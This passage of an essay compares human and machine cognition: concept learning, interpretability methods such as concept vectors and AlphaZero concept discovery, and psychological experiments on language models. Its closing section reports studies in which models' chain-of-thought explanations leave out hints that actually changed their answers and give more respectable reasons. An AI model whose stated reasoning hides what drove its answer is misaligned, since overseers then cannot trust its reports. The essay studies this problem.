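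In her view, this applies to machines as well, because AI systems can also correct themselves and reach new conclusions without further input. She was a little more cautious in Cell Press' *Like humans, AI could learn simply by thinking*, where she spoke of "what looks like learning by thinking" in large language models. The obvious example is chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. (Whether that text is a faithful account of how the model reached the answer is a separate question.)

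Noah Goodman, of the Birkbeck panel, studied with Ben Prystawski and Michael Li when such step-by-step reasoning helps. Lampinen mentions research that explains it as a rational response to "local structure", and an invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a model's training text often mentions a medicine with its active ingredient, and the ingredient with its side effects, but rarely the medicine with the side effects. If a user asks for the medicine's side effects, the model has seen little text that connects the two directly. If it first writes down the ingredient, each step relies on a connection that was common in training. The model already had both pieces of information, like the woman who counted her windows, but it had never put them together.

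### Whether people and machines learn in the same way

Williams and Lombrozo's explainers and Lampinen's agents both found patterns that others missed, but the agents' training was more like being taught than like explaining something to oneself. Nobody told the explainers whether their explanations were right, while the agents trained with a program that had the correct answers and corrected their predictions over a great many repetitions. The agents were also learning the language from scratch, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, whereas a person who already knows a language can learn from a single explanation.

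A language model with explanations in its prompt differs from both because its parameters stay the same, so any benefit must come from how it processes the prompt. The benefit of explanations in all three cases is therefore only weak evidence that the learners follow the same procedure. In David Marr's terms, they may share a computational problem, choosing among several patterns that fit the examples, but solve it with different algorithms.

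The cases where explaining hurts may be the more informative ones. Explaining slowed people down when the patterns were misleading, as it should if it makes them look for broad patterns. Nothing about Lampinen's training method implies the same weakness. If the correct explanation for an odd vehicle were "this one is an exception, so remember that it is red", an agent that learned to predict those words would probably handle the exceptions better. Language models may share this weakness with people. A preprint by Lombrozo and others, mentioned on the podcast Many Minds, covers cases in which chain-of-thought prompting makes language models perform worse. These cases are most relevant here if thinking also makes people perform worse in them.

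Lampinen and colleagues also suggest an experiment that would make the agents more like Williams and Lombrozo's participants. Researchers would train an agent to explain many tasks that people understand, then have it explain tasks for which nobody can supply the right answer. If the agent still generalised better, the improvement could not come from a teacher's corrections on the new tasks.

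## Studies of how people and machines form concepts

The explanations that helped Lampinen's agents used words such as "shape" and "texture", which a program with access to the answers matched to the objects. An ordinary trained network comes with no such labels. If a researcher reports that an image classifier relied on stripes, readers will assume that the network groups striped things much as they do, and may predict that it would also respond to a striped shirt. But the units the researcher labelled "stripes" might respond to zebras, pedestrian crossings and window blinds, but not to shirts. The explanation would fit every picture the researcher had checked, yet mislead readers about new ones.

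A concept is a representation, in a mind or a machine, that groups things and supports inferences about new members. Knowing which groupings people learn easily helps researchers judge whether a person and a network share a concept.

### Six ways to sort eight objects

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people sort eight objects that varied in three features with two values each, such as size (large or small), color (black or white) and shape (square or triangular). There are 70 ways to divide such objects into two groups of four, but only six types of division if those with the same structure, such as sorting by size and sorting by color, are counted as one. Participants saw one object at a time, guessed its group and learned whether they were right.

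In Type I, a single feature decides, so all the black objects might belong to group A. In Type VI, changing any one feature moves an object to the other group, and people can do little better than memorise all eight. Types II and IV are in between:

| Object | Type II | Type IV |
|---|---|---|
| Large black square | A | A |
| Small black square | A | A |
| Large black triangle | B | A |
| Small black triangle | B | B |
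| Large white square | B | A |
| Small white square | B | B |
| Large white triangle | A | B |
| Small white triangle | A | B |

In Type II, black squares and white triangles go in group A. Size is irrelevant, and neither colour nor shape helps on its own, since each group contains half the black objects and half the squares. In Type IV, an object goes in group A if it has at least two of the features "large", "black" and "square". Each feature is a fairly good but imperfect guide. For example, three of the four black objects are in group A.

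Adults typically find Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V (which are about equally hard), and finally Type VI. They seem to be looking for rules, because similarity alone would not produce this order. In Type II, for example, a large black square is grouped with a large white triangle, even though it has more in common with a large black triangle, which is in the other group.

Jacob Feldman proposed in 2000 that a concept's difficulty depends on its Boolean complexity, the number of conditions in the shortest formula that defines it using "and", "or" and "not". Type I needs one condition. Type II needs four, as in (black and square) or (white and triangle). Type IV needs five, as in (black and (square or large)) or (square and large). Type VI needs ten. Feldman found that people had more trouble learning concepts with longer formulas, and *Minimization of Boolean Complexity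 in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) describes the correlation as high. But adults usually find Type III harder than Type II, even though a typical Type III group, (large and black) or (small and square), also has four conditions. Feldman's procedure for shortening formulas used rules of thumb and did not always find the shortest one.

A bigger problem is that the order of difficulty depends on who is learning and how. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, point out that Type II becomes harder than Types III, IV and V when adults sort things by features they can't easily separate, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. Monkeys also find Type II harder than those three, and children find it harder than at least Types III and IV. Even when adults sort simple shapes, Type II's advantage may depend on instructions that encourage them to look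 for a rule. In the last of the online replications in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, about 73% of participants mastered Type II and 56% mastered Type IV, but error rates fell at about the same speed for both.

Pape and colleagues account for both orders by measuring how much uncertainty about an object's group remains once the learner knows some of its features. The uncertainty is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group. It is 1 bit when the groups are equally likely and 0 when the learner is sure. They add up the uncertainty with no features known, one, two and all three:

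- For Type IV, the figures are 1, 0.81, 0.5 and 0, whichever features the learner knows, so the total is 2.31.
- For Type II, knowing one feature leaves the full 1 bit. Knowing colour and shape leaves none, but knowing either of the other pairs still leaves 1. A learner who can pick out the best pair therefore has a total of 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. One who can't has the average of the three pairs, 0.67, and a total of 2.67.

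Type II is therefore easier than Type IV for a learner who can choose which features to attend to, and harder for one who can't. The two versions of the measure account for 83% and 97% of the variation in error rates in the matching experiments, though each figure comes from only six types.

In explainable AI, the length of a formula is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a recipient will understand it. Suppose the bank's network tends to refuse people who have either changed jobs or missed a payment, but not those who have done both or neither. A data scientist who is used to such rules might find this Type II concept simple, while an applicant who judges cases by how alike they are could find it very hard to learn.

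### Weighing up possible rules

Feldman's measure ranks concepts by difficulty but doesn't describe how anyone learns them. In 2008, Noah Goodman, Joshua Tenenbaum, Feldman and Thomas Griffiths published a model that does. A small grammar generates every possible rule, and gives longer rules a lower probability before the learner has seen any examples. The learner then applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(rule | examples) ∝ *P*(rule) × e^(−*b* × errors)

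Here "errors" is the number of examples that the rule puts in the wrong group, and *b* sets how heavily each error counts. The model predicts an object's group by averaging the predictions of all the rules, weighted by each rule's probability.

Type IV is hard partly because simple rules classify most of its objects correctly. Suppose that a learner is choosing between only two rules, the correct one and "black objects are in A", and that the second starts out 100 times as probable (an invented figure). Suppose also that *b* is 3 and that the learner has seen each object once. In Type IV, the short rule makes two errors, so its odds relative to the correct rule fall to 100 × e^(−6), or about 0.25, and the learner still gives it a probability of 20%. In Type II, the short rule makes four errors, and its probability falls below one in a thousand.

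*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) reports that when *b* is 3, the model's error rates for Types I to VI are 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%. Lowering *b* to 1 makes errors count for less, and Type II then becomes harder than Type III, as it is for children.

The same paper describes a neural network that learned from many practice tasks to favour the rules that Goodman's model favours, and its errors on the six types followed the same trend. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) describes a network trained on sorting tasks that a language model had written. This network also had human-like difficulties, though it learned much faster than people. Neither network stores its knowledge as a list of rules, so people's order of difficulty doesn't prove that people do.

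### Learning a character from one example

Most everyday concepts have no short logical definition. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum studied one such kind of concept, handwritten characters, in a 2015 paper. They had collected 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each character drawn online by 20 people. This collection, Omniglot, became a standard test of learning from very few examples.

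Their model, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The researchers assumed that people build characters from strokes and strokes from simpler pen movements, and that strokes relate to one another in a few ways. A second stroke might start where the first one ended, for example, or partway along it. From recordings of people drawing 30 of the alphabets, the model learned which movements and relations are common. It combines three probabilities:

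*P*(*ψ*, *θ*, *I*) = *P*(*ψ*) × *P*(*θ* | *ψ*) × *P*(*I* | *θ*)

The first is how plausible the program *ψ* is as a character. The second is how likely someone using that program is to make the pen movements *θ*, which vary each time a person draws the character. The third is how likely those movements are to produce the image *I*.

To learn a new character from one image, the model thins the ink to a line, traces routes that a pen could have taken, and keeps the few most probable programs for drawing the character. It can then judge whether a second image shows the same character by calculating how likely those programs are to produce that image. It can also draw new examples by running a program again with small variations.

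In the main test, people and the model saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, the model 3.3%, and the best neural network in the comparison 8%. In another test, judges tried to tell the model's drawings from people's and were right only 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The researchers had built the idea of strokes into the model, which helped it a good deal, but people also bring years of writing experience to the task.

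Neural networks later overtook both on classification. In a review published in 2019, Lake and colleagues reported that one network, which had extra training data, had brought the error rate down to 1.5%. Networks with only the original training data still did worse than people. Lake and colleagues also complained that most researchers had concentrated on classification and made much less progress on the other tasks, such as dividing a character into strokes or inventing a new one for the same alphabet. Someone who knows a letter can do all of these. A network that labels characters almost perfectly may therefore still have a different concept of them, which a test with a single task would miss. (ConceptARC, a later test that uses puzzles with coloured grids, varies the task for this reason.)

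### Looking for human concepts in a network

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues published a way to test whether a network's classifications are sensitive to a concept that people already have. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", a researcher does the following:

1. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activity of the units in one layer, which gives a list of numbers for each picture.
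3. She finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of lists. The direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, she calculates how the "zebra" score would change if the layer's activity moved slightly in that direction. This is ∇*h* · *v*, where ∇*h* lists the effect on the score of a small increase in each unit.
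5. She reports the share of zebra photographs for which the result is positive, and repeats the process with other random pictures to rule out chance.

For example, with two units, *v* might be (0.6, 0.8) and ∇*h* might be (2, −0.5). Their dot product is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is positive, so more "stripes" would raise the score.

The method is weakest at its first step, because the vector depends on which example pictures are used. If most of the striped pictures happen to show animals on grass, the vector may partly represent grass. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues note in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) that different sets of example pictures can lead to inconsistent results. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the layer. This assumption has worked surprisingly often, but it needn't always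 hold.

Engineers can build human concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, people label the training pictures with concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint for knee X-rays. The first part of the model learns to predict the concepts from the picture, and the second part learns to predict the diagnosis from the concepts alone. Engineers can train both parts together by minimising *L*(diagnosis) + *λ* × *L*(concepts), where each *L* measures errors and *λ* sets how much the concept errors count. If a doctor sees that the model has missed a bone spur, she can correct that value, and the second part will recalculate the diagnosis.

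This explanation can be unfaithful even though the model is designed so that the diagnosis depends only on the named concepts, because the first part usually outputs a probability for each concept rather than a yes or no. Suppose it outputs 0.91 for "bone spur" when the X-ray came from one hospital and 0.97 when it came from another. A doctor would read both as "yes", but if patients at one hospital are sicker, the second part can learn to use the difference to identify the hospital. The label "bone spur" then covers information that has nothing to do with bone spurs. Researchers call this problem leakage, and Anita Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to it in 2021. Leakage can also spoil the doctor's corrections, because if she changes the value to 1.00, she may unknowingly change the information about the hospital too. Rounding every concept to yes or no removes most of this hidden information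 but often makes the model less accurate, which suggests that the chosen concepts were not enough for the task.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Both of these methods start with concepts that people have already named. Schut, Kim and colleagues looked for concepts that people might not have. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its network's activity, even though it was never trained on human games. Because it plays better than any person, it may also have concepts that people lack.

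AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to search through possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero rated best with worse ones from the same search. They looked for a vector *v* for which *v* · *z*⁺ was higher than *v* · *z*⁻ at each step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activity of a layer along the better and worse continuations. They favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information. Such a vector represents an unlabelled feature that is stronger in the better continuation.

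Most of these vectors were no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they first used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The student had to disagree with the finished program about the best move in more than 80% of the positions that exemplified the concept. It trained on some of these positions, took a test on the rest, and improved more than a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

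The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and kept a concept only if the activity patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than those from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, as AlphaZero's network represents them, though a grandmaster may still have had the idea.

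Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve a set of puzzles covering three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
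|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for a concept that involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's position to exploit much later. In one of these, AlphaZero's plan was to tempt Black into advancing a pawn beside the king so that White could give up the queen a few moves later. After studying the solutions, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles and described one of the ideas as "not natural".

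Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the results don't support much more. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported, though probably still statistically significant. The AI student could be compared with one trained on random positions, but the study had no control group of grandmasters who did the same. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it would affect such experienced players much. The new puzzles could also have been easier by chance, since each person saw so few.

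If the result holds up, people can learn a machine's concept from examples without a description of it. This may work only for experts, who already know enough chess to see what the examples have in common. The researchers had trouble describing the concepts and suggested that a truly novel one might need a new word.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will usually need new words to understand machines' concepts. Their premise is that people and machines form different concepts, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar word may lead people to assume that the unit matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment_M",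 would remind them that they still have to find out what it means. People could also combine new words with ordinary ones, for example to ask for an answer that is short but "good" in the machine's sense.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, a small language model. Such models represent each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its numbers. One such word was meant to capture what Gemma rates as a good answer, so they trained it on answers that Gemma had scored highly, contrasted with ones it had scored poorly. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely" good tiramisu recipe, the answer was effusive. When they asked for an "extremely not" good one, Gemma refused to give a recipe. On average, Gemma scored the two kinds of answer 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word had only a modest effect. The researchers learned what the word meant by reading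 the answers, much as the grandmasters learned from puzzles.

Hewitt and colleagues also reply to several objections. One is that the gap will close by itself, because larger models keep getting better at human tasks. They expect superhuman systems to widen it. AlphaZero gives some support to both views, since it learned many human concepts unaided and apparently some non-human ones too. Another objection is that researchers should aim for a complete map of a network's parts, which would leave nothing to name. Hewitt and colleagues answer that biologists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system and still don't properly understand the worm.

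A third objection, which I find more persuasive, is that existing words may be enough if people are willing to use more of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description might always be possible, but compare using one to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. This comparison supports the view that new words would be convenient, but not the stronger claim in their title.

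Their own later work provides evidence for the objection. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma on new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, and then asked it what the words meant. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word. On average, the new words moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples, and the ordinary English descriptions moved them 83%. But the researchers used concepts that people already have, so the experiment can't show whether English would do as well for a concept like AlphaZero's.

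The same experiments also show how a familiar word can mislead. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave much shorter answers. "Lack" evidently affects these models in a way that no English speaker would guess, so a person who read it as an explanation would get the wrong idea.

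Someone has to check that people understand a label, whether it is old or new. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model could teach a person its concept in conversation, with examples and quizzes, and that researchers could then ask the person to classify new cases. This is a prediction test for a single concept. Researchers who label the parts of language models rarely run such a test. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of such labels, reports that human judges are most often used to rate whether a description fits examples they can see. A rater could approve the label "stripes" this way and still wrongly predict whether the model would apply the concept to a new example, such as a shirt.

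## Psychological experiments on language models

Researchers need access to the parts of a network to label them, and companies often refuse it. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) suggest that researchers without access can still learn a good deal by studying a network as psychologists study a person. Psychologists have inferred mental processes from behaviour since at least 1868, when Franciscus Donders used response times to separate perceiving something from choosing a response to it.

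Machine-learning researchers already test networks constantly, but mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing systems. A benchmark shows which system scores highest but not why, and the reason may be unrelated to the latest idea of that system's designers. In an experiment, the researcher changes one factor, keeps everything else the same, and looks for results that would rule out her explanation.

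Engineers at the chip company Nvidia experimented on PilotNet, a network that steers a car using images of the road. A saliency method had highlighted contours at ground level, suggesting that PilotNet relied on them. To check, the engineers shifted the highlighted pixels in some images, all the other pixels in others, and the whole image in a third set. PilotNet changed its steering about as much when only the highlighted pixels moved as when the whole image did, and very little when only the other pixels moved. If the saliency method had picked out the wrong pixels, this test would probably have revealed the error.

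Taylor and Taylor recommend four steps: document how a behaviour varies, infer its cause, find the conditions under which it stops, and alter the network to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose the bank starts using a language model to read applicants' letters, and a researcher notices that it tends to recommend refusing applicants whose letters are short. She could pad some short letters with sentences that add no information. If the model still recommends refusal, length probably isn't the cause. She could then add missing details about income, check whether the effect persists for small loans, and retrain the model on letters in which the suspected cause is unrelated to repayment.

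Experiments can sometimes reveal a network's structure too. Taylor and Taylor timed an image classifier that could stop early when a picture was easy. Its response times fell into five clear groups because it could stop and answer at five points.

### Many trials, one participant

Taylor and Taylor estimate that a psychologist can get about 300 answers from one person in an hour, and contrast this with agents that learned to play hide-and-seek over 500 million trials. Unless the developer has added a memory, a language model starts each conversation without any memory of the last one, so researchers can keep the order of questions from affecting its answers by asking each in a new conversation.

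Researchers can restart a language model repeatedly from the same point in its reasoning, which psychologists cannot do with a person. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case and gave five separate probability estimates after each piece. Each model gave 750 estimates across the 30 cases in each subject area. The design separates variation in the estimates that comes from differences in the reasoning from variation that arises afterwards.

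A thousand answers from one language model count as data from one participant. Psychologists can generalise from a sample of people because people's minds have much in common, but networks with different designs may not. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models each did a task 50 times that people had already done. The 50 runs show how much one model's behaviour varies, but they aren't equivalent to a sample of 50 people.

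A more serious problem is that a model may have seen the test during training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) discusses this for false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. Usually, one person puts an object somewhere and leaves, another person moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. GPT-4 did as well as people on published tasks, but its training text probably included them. In another study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

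New questions can introduce difficulties of their own. Tomer Ullman changed a task in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. The person could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often failed to take this into account. Other researchers later found that spelling out what someone can see through a transparent bag removed many of the errors. Those errors seem to have come from gaps in the models' knowledge of transparent bags rather than a failure to keep track of beliefs.

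### Counting to 29

Tests designed for people also tend to look for the mistakes that people make. Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990, starts instead from the problem a system has adapted to solve. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this reasoning with Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds in the ground. The nutcracker therefore needs a good memory for places, and it does better on tests of this memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds.

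A language model's main training task is to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is also called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues predicted that this would affect models even on tasks such as counting, where probability shouldn't matter. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output is the one that maximises

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

A network's answer depends on how well the input fits that answer and how common the answer is in general. If someone asks how many letters are in a list, only one number fits, so how common that number is should be irrelevant. But the network estimates the fit imperfectly, which leaves several candidates, and the more common ones have an advantage.

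Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 29 letters and the network's estimate of fit is 0.5 for "29" and 0.3 for "30", but "30" is four times as common in text. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "29" and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for "30", so the network favours the wrong answer. If the list had 30 letters and the estimates of fit were swapped, the higher frequency of "30" would favour the correct answer. McCoy and colleagues' analysis belongs to the top of David Marr's three levels, which concerns the problem rather than the procedure. They don't claim that a network carries out this calculation.

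The results for GPT-4 fitted the prediction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The original experiment used only 30 lists of each length, so this is presumably 29 correct answers against 5. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger test to rule out that longer lists were simply harder. They picked numbers at least twice as common in text as either of their neighbours, and compared accuracy for the two groups. The average list length was the same in both, but the models did much better on the common numbers.

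McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to five models. GPT-4 restored a reversed list of words to its original order 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, but 53% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. How common the task was also affected accuracy. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for each of these three shifts and fewer than 3% for any other.

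In one of its mistakes, GPT-4 decoded a message about a professor who had founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be, that is the question". If a network has almost no information about how well each answer fits the coded message, the formula favors text that is common, such as a famous quotation. Someone who could decode a shift of 13 by counting along the alphabet could decode a shift of 12 the same way. However, McCoy and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, and they note that people also find probable sentences easier to process.

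### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

These figures are out of date, because they come from a version of GPT-4 released in June 2023, which usually had to answer without working through the problem first. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for such models than others, not that the models can't do them. They noticed that a later version of GPT-4 did much better when it wrote and ran a program, which is a straightforward way to count letters.

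OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but that probability still affected its performance. Its accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable.

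For o1, the difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. That might have been because o1 got nearly everything right, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", for example, o1 was again better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. The length of its reasoning also served as a kind of response time. o1 wrote far more text when making acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same (99.9% and 100%).

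There is some evidence that familiarity still affects how well newer models perform. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models probability problems. Average accuracy was 0.96 on standard exercises and 0.59 on problems with counterintuitive answers. The lower score doesn't by itself support the theory, because people find such problems hard too. A more relevant result is that accuracy fell by over 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems in unfamiliar wording. Rational analysis would predict this drop, though the study did not repeat the letter-counting experiment.

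Rational analysis gives the bank a reason to test unusual applications more than typical ones. A language model that summarises applications is most likely to make mistakes when the correct summary is improbable. For example, if an applicant earns a lot in a badly paid occupation, the model might report a more typical income.

### Believable conclusions

Logic is another area in which researchers have compared mistakes. Consider two premises: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone knows that this is true. (The premises allow for the possibility that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette.)

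In 1983, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether the conclusions of such arguments followed from their premises. The table shows how often people said yes.

| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

People were sensitive to logic, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in both columns. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the content of an argument affected people's judgments even though validity depends only on form.

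In a study published in 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave language models and people new reasoning problems. Both were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the correct inference. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer to answer.

The similarity was weaker on the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The right choice is the D and any card that shows a number other than 3, but many people choose the D and the 3. People did much worse on this task than the large models and made different mistakes.

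A rational analysis could explain why content affects how both people and models reason. In everyday life, a false conclusion is good evidence of an error earlier in the argument, so it makes sense to distrust the argument. The effect only looks like a mistake because the experimenter has asked about form alone. But the models also learned from text written by people who make these mistakes, and may simply have copied them. The shared bias can't settle which explanation is right. People and models make different mistakes on the card task, which suggests that they don't use the same procedure.

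Ku and colleagues add that a model may have an ability but fail a test of it because of how the test is worded. This is the distinction between competence and performance.

### Probabilities that don't add up

The bank might ask a language model for probabilities as well as recommendations. It could check the answers without knowing what will happen to an applicant, because probabilities have to be consistent with one another. One rule is

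*P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B) − *P*(A or B) = 0

Suppose a model estimates that an applicant has a 0.20 chance of losing her job and a 0.30 chance of falling ill, with a 0.15 chance of both and a 0.45 chance of at least one. The first two numbers minus the last two should equal zero, but 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.10, so at least one of the four must be wrong. If the first three are right, the last should be 0.35.

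Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths used rules like this one to test GPT-4 and other models in 2024. As Ku and colleagues describe, GPT-4's judgements often broke the rules, and did so in some of the same ways as people's. When Zhu and Griffiths asked about the same event repeatedly, the answers varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do.

They connected both results to a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian sampler. According to this theory, people imagine a few cases, count how many include the event, and move the result towards 0.5 because a small sample could be misleading. If *N* is the number of imagined cases, *p* is the event's probability and *β* sets the size of the correction, the average estimate is

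(*N* × *p* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*)

With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, a person would on average judge a probability of 0.10 to be 0.18 and a probability of 0.20 to be 0.26. Suppose an applicant has a 0.10 chance of defaulting this year and a 0.10 chance of defaulting later. Someone who judged these separately would get a total of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for someone who judged the overall chance of default. The theory also accounts for the repeated answers, because the number of imagined cases that include an event varies most from one sample to the next when *p* is 0.5.

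This shows that the same formula can describe people and GPT-4, but not that GPT-4 imagines cases. In a later study, *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), when rating how likely a conclusion was, people often chose the middle of the scale and models rarely did. The task differed from Zhu and Griffiths's, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models judge probabilities as people do.

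### Reasons people give for their choices

Asking participants for an explanation would be much quicker than running these experiments, but psychologists have been wary of it since 1977, when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

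Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation work out a plausible reason from general ideas about what makes stockings good. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard a description of an experiment often guessed the same causes that participants reported. If participants had been able to observe their own decisions, they should have identified the causes more accurately than the outsiders did.

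In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Otherwise, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. This failure to notice the swap is known as choice blindness, and psychologists call sincere but false explanations like these "confabulation".

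Taylor and Taylor quote Peter Norvig of Google, who warned in 2017 that if engineers trained one AI system to decide and another to explain the decision, the second might produce explanations no truer than people's.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A language model can produce both a decision and an explanation of it, but the explanation may still omit what influenced the decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with an experiment much like the stockings experiment. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice questions, with solved examples in the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer favoured by a cue, and only one mentioned the cue. The others gave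 reasons that appeared to concern the question itself.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A). When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

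The comparison with human confabulation is apt because in both cases a factor that the researchers controlled changed the answer, but the explanation gave a more respectable reason. The cause of the omission may even be similar, since the human writing used to train a model contains many explanations that cite the merits of an answer and very few like "the last three answers were also (A)".

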